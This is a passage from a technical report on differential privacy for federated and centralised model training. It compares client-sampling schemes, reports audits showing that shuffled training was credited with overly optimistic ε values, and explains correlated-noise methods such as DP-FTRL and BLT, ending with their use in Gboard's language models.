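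Clients do not all need the same probability of taking part, and each can then account for its own privacy loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, let client i respond in each round with its own probability p_i, which it hides from the server, and train on a random fraction q_i of its records. They write that the joint effect of client participation and local data sampling is "still not fully characterized", five years after the check-in paper. For equal probabilities, their bound for one round is

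ε ≤ ln(1 + p(e^(2qε₀) − 1)/(1 − δ′)),

where δ′ limits the chance that the number of participants is far from its mean. With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and ε₀ = 1, a round has ε ≈ 0.105. For the total loss of a single client, they derive a bound proportional to q_iε₀√(p_iT) over T rounds, but leave its constant unspecified.

The bound has two problems over a full training run. First, in Li and colleagues' experiments with 100 clients, δ′ is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per round, and these terms add up to more than the target δ of 10⁻⁴ after 14 rounds. Second, under the model splitting in the title, each client keeps part of its model private, trains it without noise and reuses it in later rounds. A patient's record used in the first round can therefore affect the client's next update through the private part, even if the client does not draw that record again. Li and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude this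 indirect leakage, but their total still multiplies by the record-sampling rate in every round, as if each round used only the records drawn for it.

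## When clients or batches are not sampled as the analysis assumes

The ε of 0.60 in the running example holds only if the server includes each of a million clients independently, with probability 0.001, in every round. A server that trains on phones can rarely do this, because it has to wait for idle, charging phones to contact it. It often does not know how many such phones there are, so it cannot calculate each phone's probability of being included.

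*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) calls this cross-device training and contrasts it with cross-silo training among a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks. A coordinator can sample organisations exactly as the proofs require because they are identifiable and almost always online. However, the gain from sampling is small because there are so few of them. Drawing one hospital in ten reduces a small ε by a factor of about ten, compared with a thousand in the running example.

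The guarantee can weaken when phones are online only some of the time, even if the server samples at random. Suppose 50,000 of the million phones are online in each round and the server includes each of them with probability 0.02, so about 1,000 take part. Ana's phone is online in 500 of the 10,000 rounds and joins about 10 of them, as before. Someone who knows when she charges her phone can ignore the other 9,500 rounds, and in the remaining 500 her sampling rate is 0.02 instead of 0.001. The Rényi accountant with the sharper conversion then gives ε ≈ 3.9, up from 1.09. If only 10,000 phones are online late at night and the server still takes 1,000 of them, the rate in those rounds is 0.1. If the server accepts the first 1,000 phones that connect, the sampling analysis does not apply because there is no random draw.

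One response is to let clients make the random choice themselves, as in the check-in protocol of Liew and colleagues. Another is to give up sampling and correlate the noise across rounds. A third, common among teams that train on central servers, is to use whatever order is convenient and report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway.

### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

Most training software shuffles the records, splits them into equal batches and works through the batches in order. One run through all the records is called a pass, or epoch. A hospital that trains on its patients' records usually does this, and a federated server does the same with clients if every client takes part once before any client takes part twice.

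Poisson sampling is harder to implement than shuffling. It needs random access to the dataset, which is slow when the data does not fit in memory, and its batches vary in size. Some software recompiles the training program whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed sizes. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD, shuffled their data in practice but assumed Poisson sampling "for ease of analysis". *How to DP-fy ML* calls this mismatch common but inaccurate, and according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches.

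Shuffling records into fixed-size batches can reveal which batch holds a particular record. For example, six records are shuffled into three batches of two. Ana's record contributes +1 to the sum of its batch, or 0 if a blank has replaced it, and each of the other five contributes −1. Two of the batches then add up to −2, while Ana's adds up to 0 with her record and −1 with the blank. Her batch is identifiable in both cases because the other five records fill every place except hers.

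Poisson sampling places each record independently of the others, so an observer who knows where the other five records went learns nothing about where Ana's went. The observer has to decide whether one of the three totals is higher by 1, without knowing which. The proof of the amplification lemma relies on this independence.

Noise blurs the totals, so the difference matters most when there is little of it. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, used the same worst case, with every other record opposed to the target, to prove lower bounds on the privacy loss of shuffling. They considered one pass of 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and the relation in which a blank replaces a record:

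| Noise multiplier | Poisson sampling | Shuffling | Fixed public order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ε below 1.96 | ε above 10.994 | ε ≈ 10.997 |
| 1.3 | ε below 0.031 | ε above 0.26 | not given |

At a noise multiplier of 0.5, shuffling gives barely more privacy than choosing batches with no randomness. At 0.4, the Poisson analysis gives ε = 4 with a δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which many engineers would accept, but with shuffling the δ at ε = 4 is at least 0.226.

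Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling never gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed public order. Poisson sampling can give a weaker guarantee than a fixed order at very large ε, because a record may land in several batches. Reporting the Poisson value for a shuffled run is therefore too optimistic in the range of ε that people want, though not at every ε.

Real training takes several passes over the data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the bounds to two common variants, shuffling once and keeping that order, or reshuffling before each pass. Keeping the order gives weaker privacy because each record stays in the same batch position, so an observer can combine the evidence from all passes, as when the participation rounds are known.

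In the running example, a million clients in groups of 1,000 make 1,000 rounds per pass, so 10,000 rounds are ten passes. If the server shuffles only once, an observer can average the ten passes, which cuts the noise from S to S/√10 ≈ 0.32S. The sum of Ana's round is off by 2S, more than six standard deviations, so the observer can pick out her round almost every time. The resulting ε is 20.3, the same as for a published schedule. If the server reshuffles before each pass, ε is at least 4.1 for a single pass and therefore at least 4.1 for all ten. Poisson sampling with the same noise gives an ε of 0.60.

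Results that ignore constant factors do not show the gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), for example, derives worst-case limits for shuffling and extends them to Poisson sampling "up to constant factors". But ε appears in an exponent, so increasing it by a factor of seven can make a useful guarantee useless.

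### What an audit of shuffled training found

These lower bounds come from a simplified calculation. An audit tests the guarantee experimentally, by attacking the training procedure many times and measuring how often the attack succeeds. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024), a program runs the procedure with a target record or with a blank, chosen at random, and an attacker guesses which from the noisy results. If the attacker raises false alarms at rate a and misses the target at rate b, then

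ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ)/a).

An attacker who detects the target in half of the training runs that include it, with false alarms in 1% of the runs that don't, proves that ε is at least 3.9. Annamalai and colleagues replaced both error rates with the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals, so that chance would rarely produce an apparent violation. Their attacker computes how likely the observed results are with and without the target, accounting for every batch the target could be in.

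They took 101 combinations of noise multiplier, batches and passes from two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The first paper states openly that it shuffles and reports Poisson values. The second does not mention shuffling, but its published code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. In about two thirds of the combinations, the measured ε was substantially higher than the claimed one. These are four of them, at δ = 10⁻⁵:

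| Training task | Noise multiplier | Batches per pass | Passes | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photos of places) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The attacker in this table chooses every record's gradient, as in the example with −1 and +1. The experiment only adds up noisy numbers, and a training run attacked this way would not produce a usable model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also attacked real training runs. With a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100 clothing images, the strongest attacker measured an ε of 4.06. An attacker who chose only the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch measured 3.55, and such a small intervention should leave the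 model usable. An attacker who chose only the target's gradient measured less than 1. With batches of 1,000, the attacker who chose two gradients also found little or no violation.

The weakest attacker fails because natural gradients do not all point away from the target's, which hides the gap in the target's batch. Shuffling may therefore do little extra harm to a typical patient in a typical dataset. But the published ε must hold for every dataset and every attacker, so the claims in the table are false. The measured values reached but never exceeded the lower bounds of Chua and colleagues, which suggests that the bounds may be exact, though nobody has proved this.

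Incomplete shuffling leaks more than fully shuffling the records. To save memory, some data loaders shuffle only within a small buffer of records, and some programs split the data into batches before shuffling the batches. Annamalai and colleagues found 290 files on GitHub that shuffle after batching, against about 10,800 with the correct order, all in code for ordinary, non-private training. For a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 with full shuffling of 10,000 records, 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000, and 1.00 when the program shuffled whole batches. A federated server that queues phones in the order they connect resembles the small buffer, since phones from the same time zone connect at similar hours.

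### Fixed-size groups and other accounting mistakes

Ordinary federated averaging draws a new fixed-size group of clients in every round, rather than shuffling or using Poisson sampling. Fixed-size sampling doubles the change that adding or removing one client can make. In the earlier single-round example, ε still stayed below 0.01, but that example doesn't show whether the difference remains harmless after many rounds.

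*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, fixed-size sampling requires exactly twice as much noise as Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. With 10,000 rounds, a sampling rate of 0.001 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.96 for Poisson sampling and 15.26 for fixed-size sampling. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the fixed-size value only to 10.62.

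The factor of two matters so much because ε does not rise evenly as the noise falls. At low sampling rates, Poisson sampling gives a small ε when the noise multiplier is near 1 or higher, but ε climbs steeply below that. For fixed-size groups, the steep climb starts just below 2, so a multiplier of 0.8 chosen with a Poisson accountant is well within that range. In the running example, the Rényi accountant gives an ε of 8.3 for groups of exactly 1,000, instead of 1.09.

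| How the server chooses the 1,000 clients | ε after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Each client independently (Poisson) | about 0.60 |
| A new group of exactly 1,000 in every round | at most 8.3 |
| A new shuffle before each pass | between 4.1 and 20.3 |
| One shuffle for the whole run | 20.3 |
| A published schedule | 20.3 |

The noise, the clipping norm and the average number of rounds per client are the same in every row.

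Lebeda and colleagues found a second mistake in some accountants. An accountant has to use the pair of adjacent datasets that is easiest to tell apart. Many find that pair for a single round and reuse it for all rounds, but a different pair may be easier to tell apart over many rounds.

Their proof uses a procedure that outputs one bit. If the sampled data contains Ana's record, the bit is 1 with probability ¾, and otherwise it is 0 with probability ¾. The sampling rate is ½, so with Ana in the dataset the bit is 1 half of the time, and without her a quarter of the time. After one run, the δ needed to bound how much her presence raises the probability of an outcome is always at least as large as the δ for her absence. After two runs, that is no longer true:

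| Permitted factor e^ε | δ needed when Ana's presence makes an outcome likelier | δ needed when her absence does |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

An accountant that used only the first column would report too small a δ at the factor 4/3. It can avoid this error by computing both directions over all rounds and taking the larger result, as Google's open-source accounting library does. For Gaussian noise, Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that one direction is enough, as it is for Rényi divergences, and a wide search found no counterexample.

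The replacement relation is harder still to analyze. In their first paper on Fourier accounting, Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela assumed that Poisson and fixed-size sampling have the same guarantee under replacement. They had considered only datasets in which all other records contribute zero, which hides the effect of displacing another record from the batch. A client's update also changes from round to round, so the worst replacement may point against the other clients' updates in some rounds and with them in others. Over k rounds, an accountant has to consider k + 1 such combinations, and nobody has proved that these include the worst case. Lebeda and colleagues therefore built their accountant on the pessimistic artificial pair described earlier, and it was not generally better than the Rényi accountant.

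Their advice is to use the accountant that matches the sampling, and to disclose the mismatch when this is impossible.

### Sampling schemes that software can run

The simplest repair is to make Poisson sampling practical. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size B. If the random draw gives more than B records, the program discards the excess at random, and if it gives fewer, the program fills the batch with dummy records that have zero weight. Every batch then has the same size. The discarding changes the procedure slightly, and the analysis pays for this by adding

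T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a draw exceeds B]

to δ over T batches. In the running example, a maximum of 1,250 clients adds less than 10⁻⁹ to a δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. To build the batches for a dataset that does not fit in memory, each record picks its own batch numbers at random, and a cluster of computers then groups the records by number.

They tested this by training a model to predict clicks on 46 million online advertisements. At the same noise multiplier, models trained with Poisson sampling and with shuffling performed about equally well. When each method got the noise its own accounting required for ε = 5, Poisson sampling did better, even though the researchers set the noise for shuffling using their lower bound, which may understate the noise it needs. At very large ε, shuffling did slightly better. Without privacy noise, Poisson sampling did worse, probably because it leaves out about 37% of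 the records in a run the length of one pass over the data.

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampling method that leaves no records out. Each record goes into one batch per pass, as in shuffling, but that batch is chosen at random and independently of the other records. In the earlier example, the six records might end up in batches of three, one and two. Batch sizes vary, and the positions of the other five records no longer reveal Ana's.

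In the worst case, an observer must tell whether Ana's record added 1 to one of T noisy numbers, chosen at random, or to none of them. No formula gives the resulting δ, so a program estimates it by simulating the noise many times and averaging how far each outcome's likelihood ratio exceeds the permitted factor. Chua and colleagues made this fast for small δ and many batches. They prove that the scheme's guarantee is always at least as good as that of shuffling, and in the settings they tested it was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. At the same noise, accuracy matched that of shuffling. They also note that random check-ins amount to the same scheme, but that the earlier analysis of check-ins relied on shuffling theorems and so could not improve on their bounds. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) combines balls-and-bins sampling with correlated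 noise.

In one extension, each client joins exactly k of the T rounds, chosen at random. Feldman and Shenfeld (2025) named this random allocation, and another group proposed it that year under the name balanced iteration subsampling. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, prove that among all schemes in which clients choose their rounds independently and join k on average, this one is best at the extremes of very low and very high noise. The result is surprising because Poisson sampling is more random.

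Their argument for low noise looks at the privacy loss of a client that joins n rounds. An observer can then almost tell which rounds those were, and the loss is approximately

n/(2z²) + (√n/z) · Z + ln(probability of this set of rounds),

where Z is a standard normal variable. As z shrinks, the first term dominates. At z = 0.2, every round adds 12.5 to the loss, so a client that happens to join 13 rounds instead of 10 has a loss that is 37.5 higher. Fixing n removes this variation. The second term is then the same for every scheme, and the third is smallest when all sets of k rounds are equally likely. Joining once in each of ten blocks of 1,000 rounds, for example, allows about 2,700 times fewer sets than joining any 10 of 10,000 rounds, so it protects less.

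At such low noise no guarantee is of much use, and at very high noise random allocation and Poisson sampling perform equally well. Dong and Özgür wrote a simulation-based accountant to compare them between these extremes. Earlier accountants for random allocation were loose enough to hide its advantage. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, random allocation did better than Poisson sampling when the noise was low, allowing a noise multiplier up to 9.6% smaller.

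A δ estimated by simulation is random, so it is not a guarantee. Dong and Özgür handle this by fixing a target, testing it on fresh simulations and counting the chance of a wrong test result towards δ. The number of simulations grows like ln(1/δ)/δ and is on the order of 60 million for the δ of the running example. The simulations involve only noise, not training, so they can be split across ordinary processors.

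Random allocation suits federated learning in that every phone does the same amount of work. But a phone must be online in the round it picks. If it picks only from rounds in the hours when it is usually charging, an observer who knows those hours can again narrow down which round it picked.

### Clients that take part at different rates

None of these schemes alone handles phones that are online for very different amounts of time. A single published ε has to cover the most active phones, and ε rises steeply with the sampling rate. A phone can lower its own rate by randomly declining invitations, so that a phone online ten times as often accepts only one in ten. A phone that is rarely online cannot raise its rate, so this method evens out the guarantees but reduces the number of participants.

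Participation may also depend on the data that the guarantee is meant to protect. A night nurse's phone charges by day, and a clinic may stop contributing during a flu epidemic. The closest mathematical treatment, *On the Inherent Privacy Amplification of Missing Data* (Roburin, Pinot and Scornet, 2026), concerns datasets with missing values and treats the natural gaps as a random draw. Suppose an algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy under replacement, and p is the probability that at least part of a given record is present. If gaps depend only on values that remain visible, the amplification lemma holds for the algorithm together with the gaps, with p in place of the sampling rate. If 30% of patients' records are missing entirely, ε = 1 becomes 0.79. The gain is much smaller for a long training run, because the gaps occur once, before training, and a record that is present stays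 in every round. The lemma therefore applies to the total ε of the run, and a total of 8 falls only to 7.6.

If every record is at least partly present, p is 1 and the lemma gives no privacy gain. Roburin and colleagues still find a gain for some simple statistics, such as histograms and clipped averages, because a record with few visible values can change the answer only a little. Federated training does not benefit in the same way, because a client update can have length S even when it is computed from very few values.

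When the gaps depend on the hidden values, the chance of being present may change with the data. If that chance is p with Ana's real record and p′ with the record that replaces it, the general bound adds e^ε′ · |p − p′| to δ, where ε′ is the amplified ε. If this were a client's chance of joining a round, with p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.0011, the added term would be about 10⁻⁴, or 400 times the whole δ of the running example. The theorem also allows a smaller increase in δ in exchange for a smaller reduction in ε.

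For clients, comparing each version of Ana's data with a run in which her phone is absent avoids the extra 10⁻⁴ term. Each comparison is an ordinary case of adding or removing a client, and together they give ε′ ≈ 0.0025 for a round with ε = 1. This requires an upper bound on her chance of taking part that holds for any data she might have. The analysis still assumes a secret list of participants and a fixed denominator.

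Dependence between clients is a more serious problem. Roburin and colleagues assume that one record's gaps are independent of everyone else's, and they construct a case in which correlated gaps weaken privacy instead of strengthening it. Two people sharing a phone charger can create the same problem. If Ben's phone can train only when Ana's is unplugged, then any sign of Ben's data in a round shows that Ana's phone was absent, and the sampling argument no longer applies to her.

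Availability is also correlated over time. A phone that joined yesterday evening is likely to be online this evening, so an observer who suspects that Ana took part in one round can assign a higher probability to her taking part in the next. A bound that allowed for this dependence would need a model of when people charge their phones, and that model would have to be accurate for every client the bound covers.

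## Correlated noise: guarantees that need no random sampling

With correlated noise, the server does not have to model when phones are available, because the privacy guarantee holds even if an observer knows exactly which rounds each phone joined. The server needs only a limit on how often a phone takes part and how close together those rounds can be.

The method works because training depends on running sums of updates. With plain averaging, the model after t rounds is the starting model plus the first t average updates, so an error in one update matters only through the running sums that include it. If the server adds independent noise with standard deviation zS to each round's sum of updates, the noise in the running sum after t rounds has standard deviation √t·zS, which is 100S after 10,000 rounds in the running example. If later noise cancels part of the earlier noise, the running sums,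 and so the models, can become more accurate even if single updates become less accurate.

### Tree aggregation over eight rounds

Computer scientists developed tree aggregation around 2010 to publish running totals privately. The server groups rounds into blocks, called nodes, and adds separate noise to each node's sum once. Eight rounds have 15 nodes: eight single rounds, four pairs, two blocks of four and one block of all eight. The server builds every running total from as few nodes as possible.

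| Running sum after round | Nodes added together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

Each update enters four nodes, so an update from round 5 enters nodes 5, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. If Ana's phone joins one round, it can change four nodes by S each, a total change of √4·S = 2S in L2 norm. Each node therefore needs noise with standard deviation 2zS to give the same guarantee as a single release with noise multiplier z.

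A running sum uses at most three nodes. After round 7 its noise is √3 × 2zS ≈ 3.5zS, which is worse than the 2.6zS of independent noise. After round 8 it is 2zS, compared with 2.8zS for independent noise. In round 8 the server replaces the noise of three nodes with that of one new node, so that round's update alone contains noise of 4zS.

Eight rounds are too few for the tree to help much, but the number of nodes that an update enters or a running sum uses grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, an update enters at most 14 nodes and a running sum uses at most 13. If each client joins once, the noise in the final sum is 8.4zS instead of 100zS, and no running sum has more than 13.5zS.

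### DP-FTRL

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, used tree aggregation to train models. They called their algorithm DP-FTRL, after the optimisation method "follow the regularised leader". After each step, the server chooses the model θ that minimises

⟨s, θ⟩ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where s is the noisy running sum of all gradients so far and λ penalises models far from the starting point. The solution is θ = −s/λ, which is the same as ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/λ and tree noise.

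If every record or client contributes once, n steps satisfy Rényi differential privacy of order α with a divergence of

α⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉/(2σ²),

where σ is the noise on each node divided by the clipping norm. The proof allows data to arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks, and does not require a convex loss.

Kairouz and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with DP-SGD, which adds independent noise. They calculated ε for DP-SGD with and without amplification by sampling. On three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and EMNIST (handwritten characters), the guarantee protected one record. Unamplified DP-SGD was less accurate at the highest ε they tested than amplified DP-SGD was at the lowest. Four times as much computation did not close the gap.

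With the same computation, DP-FTRL outperformed amplified DP-SGD at the larger values of ε on all three datasets. With batches four times as large, it almost always matched or beat amplified DP-SGD, and on CIFAR-10 it did better even at the lowest ε.

For next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts, the guarantee was at the user level. With 100 users per round for 1,600 rounds, DP-FTRL again did better than amplified DP-SGD only at larger ε, but with 400 users per round it did better across the range of ε. To reach 24.5% accuracy, against 25.15% without privacy, DP-FTRL needed fewer users per round than amplified DP-SGD at every ε up to 50. For a target of 23%, it needed fewer only at ε above 8.8. Training on phones cannot rely on the random sampling that amplification requires, so the alternative there is unamplified DP-SGD, which DP-FTRL clearly outperformed.

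### Clients that contribute more than once

A client that joins several rounds can change the same node more than once, and these changes add up. Suppose a phone joins two of the eight rounds. Both of its updates enter node 1–8, so that node can change by 2S and contribute 4S² to the squared total. How many other nodes the two updates share depends on which two rounds the phone joins.

| Minimum distance between the two rounds | Worst case | Squared change in all nodes |
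|---|---|---|
| 1 | rounds 1 and 2 | 14S² |
| 2 | rounds 1 and 3 | 12S² |
| 4 | rounds 1 and 5 | 10S² |

Treating the phone's eight entries into nodes as separate would give only 8S². Noise calibrated to that value would have to be 12% to 32% larger to give the stated guarantee.

The ICML 2021 version of the DP-FTRL paper contained a mistake of this kind. For a single tree that covers several passes over the data, its proof overlooked that one client can contribute to several leaves, and several times to the same higher node. Kairouz and colleagues published an erratum with a corrected theorem and corrected results for the three image datasets. With many passes, the correction raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes amplified DP-SGD, although this ε was still below 15 in the corrected runs of 100 passes on CIFAR-10 and 50 on EMNIST. With few passes, the crossover did not move.

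A server can also start a new tree for every pass and combine the privacy losses of the trees. This simplifies the accounting, but noise no longer cancels between passes.

### Factoring the running sum

Tree aggregation is one example of a more general method. Let X be a table with one row per round, containing that round's sum of clipped updates. Let A be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that AX contains the running sums. The server chooses two matrices with A = BC, adds independent Gaussian noise Z to CX, and multiplies by B:

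B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z).

The left side gives the privacy guarantee. The noise only has to hide one client's effect on CX, and multiplying by B is post-processing. The right side shows how to run the algorithm: in each round, the server adds the matching row of C⁻¹Z to the sum of updates and trains as usual. (The tree's C is not square, so it needs a generalised inverse.)

The sensitivity of C is the largest change that one client can make to CX. If the noise has a standard deviation of z times this sensitivity, the whole run is equivalent to one Gaussian release with noise multiplier z, as *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) explains. The exact condition of Balle and Wang then gives the privacy guarantee, with no composition over rounds.

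If C is the identity matrix, the noise is independent in each round. If C = A, the server adds independent noise to every running sum. This is no better, because a client that joins round 1 changes all n sums, so its effect can have length √n·S. Better choices lie in between. Consider two rounds and

C = [1, 0; ½, 1], so that C⁻¹ = [1, 0; −½, 1].

The server adds Z₁ in round 1 and Z₂ − ½Z₁ in round 2. The running sum after round 2 then contains Z₂ + ½Z₁, which has variance 1.25, compared with 2 for independent noise. But round 2 now reveals something about Z₁, which helps an observer remove the noise from round 1. A client that joins round 1 changes CX by S in the first row and S/2 in the second, a Euclidean norm of 1.12S, so all the noise has to be 12% larger. After both rounds, the standard deviation is 1.25zS, compared with 1.41zS for independent noise.

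In *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators*, Denisov, McMahan and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the factorisation with the smallest total error. They also proved that the method remains private when each round's updates depend on earlier noisy results, as they do in training. They derived the optimal matrices for the case where each client takes part only once.

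### Why a minimum separation lowers the noise

If the client in the two-round example joins both rounds, it changes the rows of CX by S and 1.5S, a combined L2 norm of 1.80S. With independent noise the norm would be 1.41S. The final standard deviation is then 2.02zS with correlated noise and 2zS with independent noise, so correlated noise no longer has an advantage. Correlated noise works well only if a client's contributions are far enough apart that their effects on CX overlap little, if at all.

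*Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan et al., 2022) extended the method to repeated participation. It required exactly b rounds between a client's contributions, which suits a data centre, but a phone may not be idle and charging in the right round. *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh et al., 2023) relaxed the requirement to at least b rounds, which a phone can enforce by recording when it last took part.

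They also used banded matrices, in which C has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and the b̂ − 1 diagonals below it. A client that joins round i affects only rows i to i + b̂ − 1 of CX. If b̂ is at most b, the client's contributions never overlap, and the sensitivity of k contributions is √k times that of one.

In the running example, a million clients in groups of 1,000 can wait 1,000 rounds between contributions, and each joins 10 times. Suppose C is the banded square root, a simple, known choice, with 1,000 bands whose entries are 1, ½, ⅜, 5/16 and so on. The j-th entry after the first is (2j − 1)/(2j) times the one before. The final running sum then has about 17 times less noise than it would with independent noise under the same guarantee and public schedule.

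Correlated noise also compares well with secret sampling. In the running example, Poisson sampling gives ε ≈ 0.60 with noise of 100S in the final sum. Banded noise of the same final size gives ε ≈ 0.82 even if the server publishes the entire schedule, whereas independent noise with z = 1 gave 20.3 with a published schedule. However, the intermediate models are noisier with banded noise. After 1,000 rounds, the running sum contains noise of about 56S, compared with 32S under sampling. The ε calculation for banded noise also requires every phone to follow its schedule exactly.

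### Noise that fits in memory

To cancel earlier noise, the server has to store about b̂ vectors as long as the model, where b̂ is the number of bands. With 6.4 million parameters and 400 bands, that is about 10 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. The server also has to choose the number of bands and rounds before training starts. Banded noise loses much of its advantage if clients return sooner than planned.

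Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) noise needs only a few vectors. *Toeplitz* means that the entries of C depend only on how far they are from the diagonal. The diagonal entries are 1, and the entry i places below is

c_i = ω₁θ₁^(i−1) + … + ω_dθ_d^(i−1),

a sum of d terms that decay at different rates. The server keeps one buffer per term. In each round it draws fresh noise, subtracts each buffer times its ω, and uses the result. It then multiplies each buffer by its θ and adds the noise it just used. With one buffer, ω = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, the noise in the first three rounds is Z₁, then Z₂ − 0.5Z₁, then Z₃ − 0.5Z₂ − 0.2Z₁.

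*Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (2024) introduced the method for clients that take part once. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) extended it to repeated participation in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*. They tested it on Stack Overflow next-word prediction over 2,052 rounds, where each client took part up to six times, at least 342 rounds apart.

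| Noise | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree aggregation | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| Banded, 342 bands | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, 4 buffers | 23.13% | 24.83% |

BLT noise nearly matches banded noise with less than 2% of the memory. It also works for any number of rounds and depends less on guessing the separation correctly. In calculations for 2,000 rounds and two participations, BLT noise designed for a separation of 400 outperformed 400-band noise whenever the actual separation was below 390 or above 700.

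### Combining correlated noise with sampling

A data centre can both sample its data at random and correlate the noise. The standard accounting then fails because it treats the rounds as independent. Banded matrices solve this because rounds at least b̂ apart share no rows of CX. In the scheme of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the server divides the records into b groups and samples from one group at a time, in rotation.

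Suppose we train on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 2,000 steps, with 500 images per step. With independent noise, the privacy guarantee is that of 2,000 steps at a sampling rate of 0.01. With 10 bands and 10 groups of 5,000 images, it is that of 200 steps at a rate of 0.1. By the central-limit formula, where μ is proportional to q√T, this makes μ about 3.2 times larger for the same noise multiplier. To be worthwhile, correlated noise has to reduce the error in the running sums by more than that factor. One band is the same as DP-SGD, so the best choice of the number of bands is never worse than DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than with the earlier methods for ε of at least 0.5.

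Rotating through groups leaves less randomness than sampling from all the records. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) was the first to analyze correlated noise with independent sampling in every round, but its bounds can be loose. Balls-in-bins sampling, described earlier, allows a nearly exact analysis by simulation. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) uses Poisson sampling but excludes records that took part in the previous b − 1 rounds. This scheme matches the rotating groups when the noise is high and gives stronger guarantees when it is low. In the paper's experiments, the rotating groups still tended to do better at small ε, because the simulation adds a safety margin to the noise.

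*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) shows how to compute the privacy guarantee without simulation when each record joins randomly chosen rounds. In *Back to Square Roots* (2025), a model trained on CIFAR-10 with sampling at ε = 9 reached 61.8% accuracy with correlated noise and 44.6% with independent noise. The best matrix depends on whether the server samples. In *Beyond Square Roots* (2026), an optimised banded matrix had the lowest error without amplification, but newer factorisations did better with amplification when the privacy requirement was strict.

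### Deployment in Gboard

Google has used DP-FTRL since 2022 to train Gboard's language models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models for different languages and countries. The models have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters and suggest the next word or rank possible words during typing.

The guarantee protects one device, with neighboring datasets defined by replacing all of that device's data with a blank. This is equivalent to protecting a person only if that person uses a single device. The server adds the noise, and two of the models also use secure aggregation. The reported values do not include the privacy loss from what Xu and colleagues call a modest amount of tuning.

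Each round needs at least 6,500 devices, a number called the report goal. The noise multiplier of 7 is relative to the clipping norm, not the sensitivity of the whole tree. For the German model below, it corresponds to z ≈ 1.02, as z is used elsewhere in this report. The team tuned the settings with a report goal of 500. On more than three tasks, 500 devices with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 devices with a multiplier of 7, because the noise on the average update is the same.

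The table shows four next-word models. Xu and colleagues report the privacy loss as the zCDP parameter ρ, and the last column gives the corresponding ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Country | Estimated devices | Rounds | Minimum separation | Most rounds per device | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.7 |
| Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 | 6.4 |
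| Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.2 |

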